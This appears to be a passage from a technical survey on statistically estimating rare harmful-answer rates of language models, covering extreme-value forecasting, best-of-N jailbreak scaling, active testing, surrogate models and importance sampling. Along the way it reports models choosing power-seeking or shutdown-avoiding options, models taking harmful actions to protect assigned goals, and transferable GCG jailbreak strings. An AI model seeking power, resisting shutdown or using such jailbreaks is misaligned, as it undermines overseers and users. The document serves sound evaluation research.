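The same line can forecast how many prompts are dangerous. Jones and colleagues define the *behavior frequency* as the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above some threshold τ. An evaluator converts τ to a score and reads the share from the line:

S = exp(aψ(τ) + b)

In the example above, about one prompt in 2.4 billion would draw a harmful answer more than half the time. To test such forecasts, the researchers used the keyword probabilities described earlier, because the probability of a whole sentence rarely gets high enough. The forecasts were off by about 0.8 powers of ten on average, compared with 3.7 for the log-normal fit. A curve that slightly underestimates the worst scores can make prompts above a high threshold look thousands of times rarer than they are.

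To estimate the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer when each prompt gets one answer, they simulated deployments. They gave each simulated prompt a random position in the distribution of risk. They took its elicitation probability from the test set if the position was within the range tested, and from the line if it was beyond that range.

In the example, this gives an average failure rate of about 1.3 in a million, and a 12% chance of at least one harmful answer across 100,000 prompts. More than 90% of the failure rate comes from prompts rarer than one in a thousand. The test set would include hardly any of these, so most of the estimate depends on the line.

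Jones and colleagues also forecast actions that a model might take against its users' interests. They used 100,000 system prompts, instructions that set up a model for a task such as sales or medical advice. Under each one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Here p is the probability that the model chooses the misaligned option.

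| Forecast | Average error, Gumbel-tail (powers of ten) | Average error, log-normal (powers of ten) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt, fixed answer | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency, keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, fixed answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst system prompt, misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behavior frequency, misaligned choice | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The errors for the worst system prompt are small partly because the model chooses between only two options, so the highest probabilities are often large, which leaves little room for error on this scale. When no system prompt in the test set made the misaligned choice more likely than not, the extreme-value method's error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal fit. The two methods did about equally well at predicting average behavior over random sets of ten questions. Choosing an option in a made-up scenario may also be a poor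 guide to what a model does with real tools.

### How much depends on the straight line

Fitting a straight line assumes that ξ is zero, which ten scores are too few to confirm. By the formula that Zhou uses, an estimate of ξ from k scores has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k, which is 0.32 for ten scores when ξ is zero. In the example, if the scale stays the same, the forecast for 100,000 prompts rises from 1.7% to 79% when ξ is 0.3 and falls to 0.026% when ξ is −0.3.

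Zhou shows that such estimates can mislead when the sample is small. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, the toxicity scores of a small Qwen model's answers had an estimated ξ of 0.69. After Zhou added random noise to the model's input, the estimate rose to 0.97. Both fitted curves passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, so nearly all of the earlier difference was due to chance. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a true difference of 0.1 in ξ requires about 1,570 scores above the threshold for each model, or about 31,400 prompts per model if the threshold is at the top 5%.

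Even the larger estimates were wrong, because the toxicity scores couldn't exceed 1 and clustered just below it. When Zhou stretched the scale with a logarithmic transformation and looked at the top 1% of scores, ξ fell to between −0.18 and 0 for the four models tested. This gives some support to Jones and colleagues' choice of a stretched scale and a nearly exponential tail, though Zhou measured toxicity scores rather than elicitation probabilities.

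A distribution can also belong to the Gumbel family without having a straight tail at any practical sample size. Schwarzer and Niekum give the normal distribution as an example. Its tail falls faster than an exponential one, so a straight line fitted to the top scores overestimates how bad the worst prompts will be. With log-normal scores, the line underestimates it.

### When the evaluator has only sampled answers

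Jones and colleagues calculated most of their elicitation probabilities from the token probabilities of fixed answers. An evaluator with sample-only access has to send each prompt k times and count the harmful answers. The smallest nonzero rate the evaluator can record is 1/k, and a prompt that draws no harmful answers in k samples has a recorded p of zero and a ψ of minus infinity.

In the example, the worst of the 1,000 prompts fails once in 10,000 answers. An evaluator who takes 100 answers to each prompt has a 99% chance of seeing no failures even from this one, and would probably have no scores to fit a line to. They would need three million answers to the tenth-worst prompt to expect three failures from it. Because they don't know in advance which prompts are the worst, they might need that many for every prompt, or three billion in total. Plain sampling would take about 76 million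 answers to measure the overall failure rate to within 10%.

Estimating each prompt's p by counting harmful answers also creates false tails, because chance makes some counts higher than others even when p is the same. Suppose all 1,000 prompts have a p of 1%, and the evaluator takes 100 answers to each. The top ten might consist of three prompts with five harmful answers and seven with four. Extrapolating a line through these scores gives a probability of about 11% for the worst of 100,000 prompts, when the true probability is still 1%. Taking more answers per prompt reduces this error, and so does drawing fresh answers to the highest-scoring prompts.

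Jones and colleagues tested a version of the method that uses sampled answers on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 when fewer than ten prompts had produced a failure, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained the keyword. They then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast failure rates in deployments of up to 10,000. Forecasts of the worst prompt's failure rate had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. Using the highest rate in the test set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of 3. When no test prompt failed more than half the time but one in the deployment set did, the method forecast this correctly 75% of the time.

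This result is useful to an outside evaluator, but only for failures that are already fairly common. Sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts would cost $1,200 at the Claude Fable 5.2 price used earlier. The experiment doesn't show that the method works when nearly every prompt fails less than once in 10,000 answers. Jones and colleagues suggest saving samples by dropping prompts that are unlikely to be among the worst, but an evaluator can't identify those until some prompts have failed.

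### Fitting a distribution to the counts

Instead of treating the recorded rates as exact, an evaluator can model the counts, including the zeros. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that the elicitation probabilities of different prompts follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The number of harmful answers to each prompt then follows a *beta-binomial* distribution. If prompt i gets b_i answers and s_i of them are harmful, the chance of that count is

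C(b_i, s_i) × B(s_i + α, b_i − s_i + β) / B(α, β)

where C counts the ways to choose s_i answers from b_i and B is the beta function. The evaluator finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. A prompt with no failures in 100 answers then counts as evidence that its p is probably small, not that it is zero.

Researchers mostly use this model to forecast repeated attempts at the same prompts, not the risk of new ones. The expected share of prompts that fail at least once in k attempts is

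1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives that, for large k, the share of prompts that haven't yet failed shrinks in proportion to k^(−α). A small α means that many prompts have failure probabilities close to zero, so the last of them take a very large number of samples to fail.

The older approach is to plot the success rate against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues explain that this works badly because the points all come from the same answers, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The success rate may also not follow a power law until the number of attempts is larger. In their tests, the straight line often predicted success rates above 100%. The beta-binomial forecasts were the most accurate across math problems, programming problems and harmful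 requests.

Kazdan and colleagues also take each new sample from the prompt with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts. They do this because the forecast for large k depends mainly on the prompts that rarely succeed. In simulations, this helped most when a few prompts were much harder than the rest.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, applied the same model to jailbreaks. Their preferred formula starts from the share of requests that succeeded within n attempts, A(n), and uses only α from the fit:

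A(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)^α

If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%. The researchers tested this method on 159 harmful requests with three kinds of attack, two target models and two graders. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 attempts were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points. A naive forecast, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12 points because it gives a request that failed 100 times no chance of succeeding.

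These attacks were very effective, with true success rates between 72% and 100% after 1,000 attempts, and the forecast covered only a tenfold increase. Kazdan and colleagues had 10,000 attempts per prompt, so they couldn't verify single-attempt probabilities below about 1 in 10,000.

The Beta distribution also makes the strong assumption that p is never exactly zero, so the forecast always rises to 100% with enough attempts. Suppose half of all requests never succeed on one model, while on another the same half succeed once in 100,000 attempts. With 100 attempts per request, the success counts for that half would almost always be zero on both models. After a million attempts per request, nearly all of those requests would have succeeded on the second model and none on the first.

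A mixture of several Beta distributions is more flexible. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) fits one and chooses the number of components with a standard criterion that penalizes complexity. In tests on math and science questions, the method used 5 attempts per question to forecast results over 60. On 3,600 science questions, its average error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for the naive method.

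A single component scored best on the criterion in every fit, so five attempts per question didn't reveal any separate groups. With only 30 questions, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. Tironi and colleagues recommend counting directly once the evaluator can run as many attempts as the forecast covers.

### Reading the risk of new prompts from the test set

Angell and colleagues forecast the worst of n new prompts without assuming any formula for the tail. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is at most τ. If the new prompts are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that at least one exceeds τ is

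1 − F(τ)^n

They estimate F(τ) directly from the test set. To check the forecast, they randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewrites from their rewording experiment to the test set and the rest to the deployment set. The forecasts were close to the actual results at several values of τ.

This test favored the method. Each request had 25 rewrites, so a random split almost certainly put versions of every request in both sets. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but not whether it can predict the effect of new requests.

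Without a formula for the tail, the method also loses most of its ability to extrapolate, because it can't estimate risk beyond the worst prompt tested. If no test prompt exceeds τ, the estimate of F(τ) is 1 and the forecast risk is zero for any n. If one prompt in a test set of about 2,300 exceeds τ, the forecast risk for 1,000 new prompts is 35%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 91%.

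Their estimates of p(x) required a model's weights, but an evaluator with only samples can still use the formula for high thresholds. For example, 100 answers per prompt are enough to distinguish most prompts that fail half the time from those that fail 10% of the time.

### A kind of prompt missing from the test

All of these forecasts can fail badly if the test set lacks the kind of prompt that causes the worst failures. Suppose that in the earlier example, one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual phrasing that makes the model answer harmfully half the time. Even if the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 test prompts uses that phrasing.

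| Quantity | Forecast when the test misses the phrasing | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Typical worst prompt among 100,000 | 1.7% | 50% |
| Overall failure rate | 1.3 in a million | 51 in a million |
| Chance of a harmful answer to 100,000 prompts | 12% | 99% |

If no test prompt uses the phrasing, the ten highest test scores lie on the same straight line as before, so checking the fit reveals nothing. If one does, its score is far above the other nine and makes the fitted line much flatter. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts then jumps to 99.9%. The evaluator would at least see that one point is off the line, but neither forecast is close to 50%.

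Schwarzer and Niekum mathematically divide the forecast error into chance variation in the top scores, the curvature of the tail, and the effect of a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. With ten scores, chance variation tends to make the forecast too high, which fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34% of forecasts were too low. A missing kind of prompt and a tail heavier than exponential both make the forecast too low.

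They also tested forecasts on real users' prompts, measuring the probability that a model's reply to a WildChat prompt marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. For a small Qwen model, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. They chose this case to illustrate a large error, but it involved only about eight times as many prompts, and the two sets came from a random split.

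Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its worst scores are easier to forecast. They repeatedly use a small set of prompts to forecast the worst scores in a large set, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. In two artificial settings, a chatbot guarding a password and an agent avoiding traps, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60. The method requires the ability to train the model, so an outside evaluator would have to ask the developer to apply it.

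An evaluator can reduce the danger by listing kinds of prompt on which the model might behave differently, such as other languages or long conversations, and testing each kind separately. The evaluator then combines the separate forecasts into one for the whole population, according to how common each kind is. This method doesn't cover kinds of prompt that nobody has thought of.

### Prompts that change after release

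Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and did not test what happens when the distributions differ. Feng and colleagues likewise warn that their fitted parameters may change with the set of requests.

The formula can account for one simple kind of drift. If every prompt in the risky tail becomes c times as common, the share of prompts above any high score is also c times as large. The worst of n prompts is then as bad as the worst of c × n would have been, and the forecast becomes

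Q = −(log n + log c + b) / a

In the example, if risky prompts become 100 times as common, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts rises from 1.7% to 16%, and the expected number of harmful answers rises from 0.13 to 13. The average is more sensitive to this drift than the worst case because when people send known bad prompts more often, the model gives more harmful answers, but no single prompt becomes more dangerous.

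Real drift is rarely this even. A new jailbreak raises the elicitation probability of any request it accompanies. This adds prompts that may have had no counterpart in the test set, and no value of c corrects for that.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release, using the highest elicitation probabilities in recent traffic to predict how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. The test prompts would then reflect what users currently send, and the evaluator would have far more of them. Outside evaluators usually can't see the traffic, but they can repeat the test with newly collected prompts, including jailbreaks made public since the last test.

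## Surrogate models of the target's failures

An evaluator who can't run enough queries on the target can get some information from a surrogate, a substitute that takes less compute or is easier to access. One kind of surrogate is a *failure predictor*, which estimates from a prompt alone how likely the target is to answer it harmfully. Another is a *stand-in model*, usually one with open weights, which the evaluator studies in place of a closed model. The small model in RareTrap only generates prompts, so it is neither kind of surrogate.

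### Three ways to use a predictor

Let s(x) be the predicted chance that prompt x gets a harmful answer, and let f(x) be 1 if the target's sampled answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Running the predictor usually costs much less than querying the target and grading its answer, so the evaluator can compute s(x) for a large number of prompts, N, and test the target on only n of them.

The cheapest estimate of the failure rate μ is the average prediction:

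μ̂ = (1/N) × Σ s(x_i)

Using more prompts doesn't remove the predictor's bias. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the predictor gives every safe prompt a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the estimate will be at least ten times too high, even with a billion prompts. Without testing the target, the evaluator can't tell the size or direction of the bias.

The evaluator can instead use s(x) to choose which prompts to test more often, then reweight the results as in importance sampling. The resulting estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is bad, as long as every prompt has some chance of being selected.

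The *difference estimator* keeps the average prediction but corrects it with n randomly chosen tests:

μ̂ = (1/N) × Σ s(x_i) + (1/n) × Σ (f(x_j) − s(x_j))

The second term estimates how far the predictions are off, so the bias cancels on average. The variance is

Var = Var(s)/N + Var(f − s)/n

With predictions for enough prompts, the first term is negligible, and the precision depends on the predictor's errors.

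### What a missed failure costs

Suppose the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and a predictor picks out a group of prompts that contains 80% of the failures. The other 20% are scattered over the remaining prompts. Plain sampling needs a million tests to measure the rate with a relative standard error of 10%.

The table shows how many tests the two unbiased methods need with three predictors. It does not count the compute used for predictions, and it assumes that s(x) is the correct average failure rate for each group. The last column also assumes that the evaluator divides the tests between the groups in the best proportion (Neyman allocation).

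| Prompts in the predicted group | Share of the group that fails | Tests needed, difference estimator | Tests needed, choosing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.8% | 994,000 | 286,000 |
| 1.8 in 10,000 | 44% | 644,000 | 208,000 |
| 0.8 in 10,000 | 100% | 200,000 | 200,000 |

The first predictor barely improves the difference estimator, even though prompts in its group fail 80 times as often as average. Nearly all the variance comes from which answers turn out to be harmful, and knowing that a prompt has a 0.8% chance of failing doesn't identify those answers. The share of tests saved is roughly the share of failures in the group multiplied by the group's failure rate, or 80% × 0.8% = 0.64%. Using the predictor to choose prompts works better because the evaluator can run 17% of the tests on 1% of the prompts.

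Both methods need at least 200,000 tests, the number plain sampling would take to measure the missed failures alone, which occur on 2 in 100,000 prompts, with the same absolute error. Improving the predictions for the other 80% of failures can't lower this minimum.

If an evaluator with the third predictor tests only 10,000 random prompts, there is an 82% chance that none of them is a missed failure. In that case, every difference f(x) − s(x) is zero, and the estimate is 8 in 100,000 with an interval of almost no width, although the true rate is 10 in 100,000.

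*Scoring What Matters* (2026) warns that two common intervals, the bootstrap and Student's, collapse in this way. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the rate of missed failures is 3.7 in 10,000 here. Adding this to the average prediction gives an upper limit of about 4.5 in 10,000 for the failure rate, most of which allows for failures the predictor might have missed.

### Active testing

The method of choosing prompts and reweighting them has mostly grown out of research on classifiers. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, drew test cases one at a time from a fixed pool, without replacement. If the m-th of n tests had probability q_m of selection from the cases that remained, its weight was

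v_m = 1 + (N − n)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1)

When every remaining case is equally likely to be chosen, all the weights are 1. The researchers made cases with a higher predicted loss more likely to be chosen, but set a minimum probability so that no weight became very large. On image classifiers, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random testing for the simpler datasets and about half as many for a harder one.

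Using a standard network's own uncertainty to predict its errors worked worse than random testing when the network was trained on only 250 images. In a larger experiment, this method underestimated some losses by orders of magnitude because the classifier assigned high confidence to its wrong answers. A group of separately trained networks avoided most of these underestimates. For rare failures, an evaluator should likewise be wary of asking the target which prompts it would answer harmfully.

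A year later, in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) averaged the predictions over the whole pool and used the test results only to improve the predictor. This beat reweighting on three image datasets, even though the predictor learned nothing from the test labels in those experiments. However, the test images came from the same source as the predictor's training images.

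In another experiment, neither the classifier nor the predictor was trained on handwritten sevens before the test. Averaging still performed best if the researchers kept retraining the predictor on test results, but did poorly if they didn't. Early in that experiment, the limited size of the pool accounted for 0.00013% of the error, and nearly all the rest came from imperfect training of the predictor.

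Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the method's computation enough to make it practical for language models. They gave the predictor a few labeled examples in its prompt and never retrained it. The predictor could be much smaller than the target. For instance, they used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to help test the 70-billion-parameter version on sentiment, hate speech and other classification tasks. The error of the estimated loss was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random testing. Averaging the predictions mostly did worse than reweighting because the predictors were too crude.

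In most of this research, running the target is inexpensive and correct labels are expensive. A safety evaluator, by contrast, has to pay for a query to find out how the target will answer. Berrada and colleagues also tested a setting closer to the evaluator's, where they had all the labels and had to choose which cases to run through the target. Their method beat random selection on three of four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends active testing to tasks with free-form answers.

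In Berrada and colleagues' experiments, active testing did badly on one sentiment dataset when the larger Llama model was the predictor. The researchers looked at the 45 cases with the highest loss and found that 75% had wrong labels. An evaluator who searches for harmful answers in this way may likewise find many of the grader's false alarms.

The errors in these experiments were also common enough to appear in a few hundred tests. When failures occur once in 100,000 answers, the evaluator has hardly any examples to train a predictor on. The evaluator can use failures from red-teaming, from other models or from a less safe variant of the target, but these may differ from the target's own failures.

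### Prediction-powered inference

The difference estimator comes from survey sampling. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, adapted it to machine-learning predictions and gave the 95% interval

μ̂ ± 1.96 × √(Var(f − s)/n + Var(s)/N)

We discussed the same method earlier for graders, where the grader predicts a human's label. Here the predictor must estimate the result before the target answers.

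The interval doesn't assume that the predictor is accurate, but it does require that the predictor's training data be separate from the test data and that the sample be large enough for the normal approximation. For rare failures, the sample must include many of the predictor's errors, so even 10,000 tests can be too few.

A predictor can also make the estimate worse. Suppose the second predictor in the table gives s(x) = 1 for its whole group instead of 0.44. Per million prompts, it misses 20 failures and raises 100 false alarms, so the difference estimator needs 1.2 million tests, more than plain sampling. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) corrects this by multiplying the predictions by a factor λ, estimated from the data. With the best λ, about 0.44, the number of tests falls back to 644,000. But if the tests contain no failures, the estimated λ and the estimated failure rate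 are both zero, and the evaluator has only the rule of three to bound the failure rate.

The two unbiased methods can also work together. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, test each prompt with a probability π(x) that rises with the predictor's uncertainty, and use

μ̂ = (1/N) × Σ [s(x_i) + (f(x_i) − s(x_i)) × t_i/π(x_i)]

where t_i is 1 if the evaluator tests prompt i and 0 otherwise. In experiments that included opinion surveys, census records and protein data, they found that this could save more than 80% of the labels that classical methods need.

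Confident mistakes by the predictor increase the variance of this method's estimate. A failure with s(x) = 0 adds a term proportional to 1/π(x) − 1. If an evaluator tests 100,000 of ten million prompts at random, π is 1% and that term is 99. If the predictor's confidence lowers π to 0.1%, the term is 999, so each such failure adds about ten times as much variance. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) describes the method as brittle when the uncertainty scores are noisy, and *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) proposes a more cautious way to choose which prompts to test.

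### Predicting how long a prompt stays safe

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) predict how many times a user can send a prompt before getting an unsafe answer. They train a predictor on one set of prompts and check it on another, sampling answers to each prompt up to a preset limit. They then lower the predictions until, for example, no more than an estimated 10% of prompts fail sooner than predicted. The method needs only sampled answers and a grader.

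The guarantee holds however inaccurate the predictor is, with an allowance for the limited number of prompts, but only on average over prompts. If a tenth of all prompts failed every time, the predictor could be wrong about all of them and still meet the 90% target. The method therefore can't show that the overall failure rate is low. The evaluator also can't check a prediction beyond the cap, so a cap of 1,000 answers can't support a claim that a prompt will stay safe for a million.

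### SCARCE

Splitting needs a score for how close an answer came to failing, and such a score is hard to write by hand. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong et al., 2026) learns one from examples. It feeds each answer to a grading model and uses the model's internal activations, a list of numbers, to represent the answer. It then compresses this list and scores the answer by its position along a line on which harmful and harmless answers separate. Splitting estimates how often the score passes a threshold.

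Some answers above the threshold are harmless and some harmful ones fall below it, so the researchers correct the estimate with labeled examples:

P(harmful) = P(above threshold) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of answers above the threshold that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that are above it. If 1% of answers pass the threshold, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%, the estimated rate is 0.8%.

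SCARCE needs the grader's weights but only sampled answers from the target. In the language-model experiment, the target was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the grader was Llama-Guard-3-8B, which anyone can download. An outside evaluator could therefore apply the method to a closed model if they had enough labeled failures from it.

In the experiment, another model attacked the target over 20 turns for each of 2,016 requests, about half of them harmful, and caused those failures 5% to 25% of the time. Because failures at that rate are not rare, the researchers multiplied the rate by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as 1 in 1,000, and treated harmful answers to everyone else as negligible.

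The estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. When the researchers switched to another style of attack, the error was about 42% with the old precision and recall, and 2.93% after they measured both again. The score carried over to the new attacks, but the correction based on precision and recall had to be redone, which requires labeled failures from the new distribution.

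False alarms can inflate the estimate here too. Wang and colleagues calculate that if one user in 1,000 is an attacker, the estimate doubles when ordinary answers pass the threshold only a thousandth as often as attackers' answers do.

The paper also gives a guarantee that holds whenever the evaluator stops. Under its assumptions, there is at most a 5% chance that the estimate ever exceeds 20 times the true probability. This puts a lower limit on the true probability, a twentieth of the estimate, but no upper limit. The guarantee therefore doesn't support the appendix's description of the reported estimate as a valid upper bound.

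### Studying an open model in place of a closed one

An evaluator who uses an open-weight model as a stand-in for the target can easily sample millions of answers, read token probabilities and inspect activations. But the results may not hold for the target, because failure rates differ greatly between models. Angell and colleagues found this for harmful answers, and Eshra and colleagues found it for over-long ones.

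Models with similar average performance can still differ in their rare failures. On one of the arithmetic templates that Kim and colleagues tested, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of versions and the Qwen math model on 0.0614%. Both were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen failed 2.4 times as often. The models also differed in where they failed. Qwen's mistake with one cup of water accounted for most of its failures on the sugar problem, but the paper reports no failure pattern for the other two models on that problem, apparently because they failed on it too rarely.

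Jailbreaks carry over from a surrogate to the target better than failure rates do. GCG, an automated attack from 2023, adds a string of odd-looking text to a request. Strings that researchers found using open models also worked on several commercial models of the time, though much more often on some than on others. Like other red-teaming successes, a jailbreak that carries over shows that the target can fail but doesn't measure how often it does.

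A stand-in model can still help the evaluator rank prompts by risk. Berrada and colleagues found that older models and models from another family could guide testing of a target, though weaker ones helped less on harder questions. Suppose the 1% of prompts that look riskiest on the stand-in contain half of the target's failures. The evaluator can then reduce the total number of tests needed by a factor of 1.7 by allocating 9% of them to those prompts. If the ranking is worthless, the same plan takes only about 8% more tests than plain sampling.

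### Training a copy on the target's answers

The evaluator could try to make a better stand-in by training an open model to imitate the target. If they collect 100,000 ordinary answers from a target with a failure rate of one in a million, there is a 90% chance that none is harmful. In that case, the training data look just like data from a model that never fails, so the copy's failure rate depends on the open model and the training method instead of the target's rare failures.

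Drawing a billion answers from the copy would measure the copy's failure rate very precisely but add no information about the target. The 100,000 original answers would be only about 2.5 times as likely to contain no failures at a true rate of one in a million as at ten in a million, so even perfect training on them couldn't reliably distinguish the two rates.

Adding harmful answers from red-teaming to the training data would teach the copy what some failures look like, but not how often the target produces them, because the evaluator chose how many to include.

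### From a ranking to a confidence bound

An evaluator can use a stand-in model, an imitation or an untested predictor to rank prompts. To get a point estimate of the target's failure rate, the evaluator also has to test the target on prompts chosen with known probabilities, including some that the surrogate rates as safe. Reweighting and the difference estimator are then both correct on average, though a small sample can miss the failures that the surrogate missed.

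An upper limit is harder to improve. If 100,000 randomly chosen prompts all get harmless answers, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. If the evaluator uses 20,000 of those tests on a predicted group that makes up 1% of prompts, 80,000 are left for the rest. Even if every answer is harmless, the limit on failures outside the group is already about 3.7 in 100,000.

If the evaluator assumes that the predicted group contains at least 80% of the target's failures, runs all 100,000 tests on that group, and finds no harmful answers, the limit for the overall failure rate is about 4 in 10 million, 80 times lower than with random testing. The evaluator can measure the predictor's recall on other models' failures, but can't confirm the 80% figure for this target without a representative sample of the target's own failures.

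## What token probabilities add

An evaluator who can read the target's token probabilities can calculate the exact probability of a particular answer and the importance weight of a whole answer, which samples alone can't provide. With the weights, the evaluator can draw answers from a source that misbehaves often and still estimate how often the target misbehaves. A developer could grant access to these probabilities without sharing the model's parameters.

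### Scoring a stated answer

To score an answer, the evaluator submits the prompt with the answer already written after it. The model processes the whole text in a single pass and computes, at every position, the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The evaluator takes the probability of the token that actually comes next and multiplies these numbers together. For a prompt x and an answer y with T tokens,

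P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_(T−1))

This costs the same whether the answer has a probability of one in ten or one in 10³⁰.

Almost any specific long answer is extremely improbable, even a harmless one. If an answer has 300 tokens with a typical probability of 79.4% each, its probability is about 10⁻³⁰. At a billion answers a second, the model would take about 30 trillion years on average to produce it once. If the evaluator draws a million samples without seeing it, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in a million, which is 3 × 10²⁴ times the answer's actual probability. Sampling can't recover the importance weight either, because the weight is a ratio of two probabilities this small.

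The elicitation probability p(x) is the sum of the scores of all harmful answers, so the score of a single harmful answer is a lower bound on p(x), and usually a very low one. A prompt can draw harmful answers 1% of the time even if each of them has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, because there are so many ways to word one. Jones and colleagues used the scores of single answers in place of p(x) in most of their forecasts.

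Sometimes one token nearly decides the outcome. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes tests in which a model picks a harmful or a refusing answer token and then acts. When the researchers inserted the harmful token, the model took the harmful action about 98% of the time. When they inserted the refusing token, it still did so about 3% of the time. If w is the probability of the harmful token, the rate of harmful actions is about

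0.98 × w + 0.03 × (1 − w)

The token's probability closely predicted the rate of harmful actions in these tests, but it would predict rare failures poorly. If w were one in a million, the model would still act harmfully about 3% of the time, nearly always after choosing to refuse.

### Adding up harmful answers

The evaluator can raise the lower bound by adding the probabilities of many different harmful answers. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for such answers in a tree whose branches are the possible next tokens. Their program repeatedly extends the most promising partial answer. When the grader flags a partial answer, the program adds its probability to the bound and stops extending it, because it counts every continuation of a flagged text as harmful. The program uses the model's internal activations to decide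 where to search, but calculating the bound requires only token probabilities. The bound has no sampling error, even if the search is poor.

In one test, the researchers asked Phi-4 for the ingredients of an explosive and counted any answer that named one of three chemicals. They sampled from the 20 most likely tokens at each step, at a temperature of 1. The lower bound on the probability of such an answer was 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Plain sampling with the same budget of only 1,000 tokens, enough for about 11 answers, found no such answers and gave an upper limit of 28%. An evaluator with both results would know that the model can give such an answer, and that it does so between three times in 100 trillion and 28% of the time.

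*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) similarly approximates the total probability of harmful continuations with a limited tree of likely ones. Neither method accounts for harmful answers outside the part of the tree it has searched.

### Importance sampling over answers

Importance sampling can estimate the whole sum, including answers that no search has found. The earlier version of the method changed which prompts the evaluator sent, so the evaluator already knew every weight. Here the prompt x stays fixed, and the proposal Q is a distribution of answers. Let h(y) be 1 if answer y is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Multiplying and dividing by Q(y) gives

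p(x) = Σ_y P(y | x) × h(y) = Σ_y Q(y) × [P(y | x) / Q(y)] × h(y)

The expression on the right is the average of h(y) × P(y | x)/Q(y) over answers drawn from Q. The evaluator can therefore draw k answers from Q and calculate

p̂(x) = (1/k) × Σ h(y_i) × w(y_i)

The weight w(y) is a product over the tokens of the answer:

w(y) = Π_t P(y_t | x, earlier tokens) / Q(y_t | earlier tokens)

The estimate is correct on average if Q can produce every harmful answer that the target can. Angell and colleagues show that, for a model that reasons before it answers, the product has to include the reasoning tokens, even if the grader reads only the final answer. An evaluator who can't get probabilities for hidden reasoning therefore can't calculate the weights.

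The simplest proposal is the target itself under a different instruction, such as a system prompt that tells it to answer every question. With x′ as the altered prompt, the steps are:

1. Sample k answers to x′ and grade them.
2. Score each harmful answer twice, once as an answer to x and once as an answer to x′.
3. Divide the score under x by the score under x′ to get the answer's weight.
4. Add up the weights and divide by k.

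Harmless answers contribute zero, so the evaluator doesn't need to score them. Using one model for both roles also avoids comparing models that divide text into tokens differently.

Suppose the target starts to comply one time in 10,000 under x and half the time under x′. Suppose also that once it starts to comply, it always gives a harmful answer, and the wording that follows is equally likely under both prompts. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 100 of 200 answers are harmful, the estimate is 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 7% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need two million answers to get the same standard error.

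### How small mismatches multiply

In practice, an instruction that makes the model comply also changes how it words the answer. As with long prompts, small differences multiply from token to token. Let σ be the standard deviation of ln(P/Q) for a single token. If the tokens' differences are independent, the logarithm of the weight has a variance of σ²T over T tokens. If that logarithm is also roughly normal, the uneven weights multiply the number of samples needed by about

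exp(σ²T)

| Mismatch per token, σ | 50 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (about 5%) | 1.1 | 2.1 | 12 |
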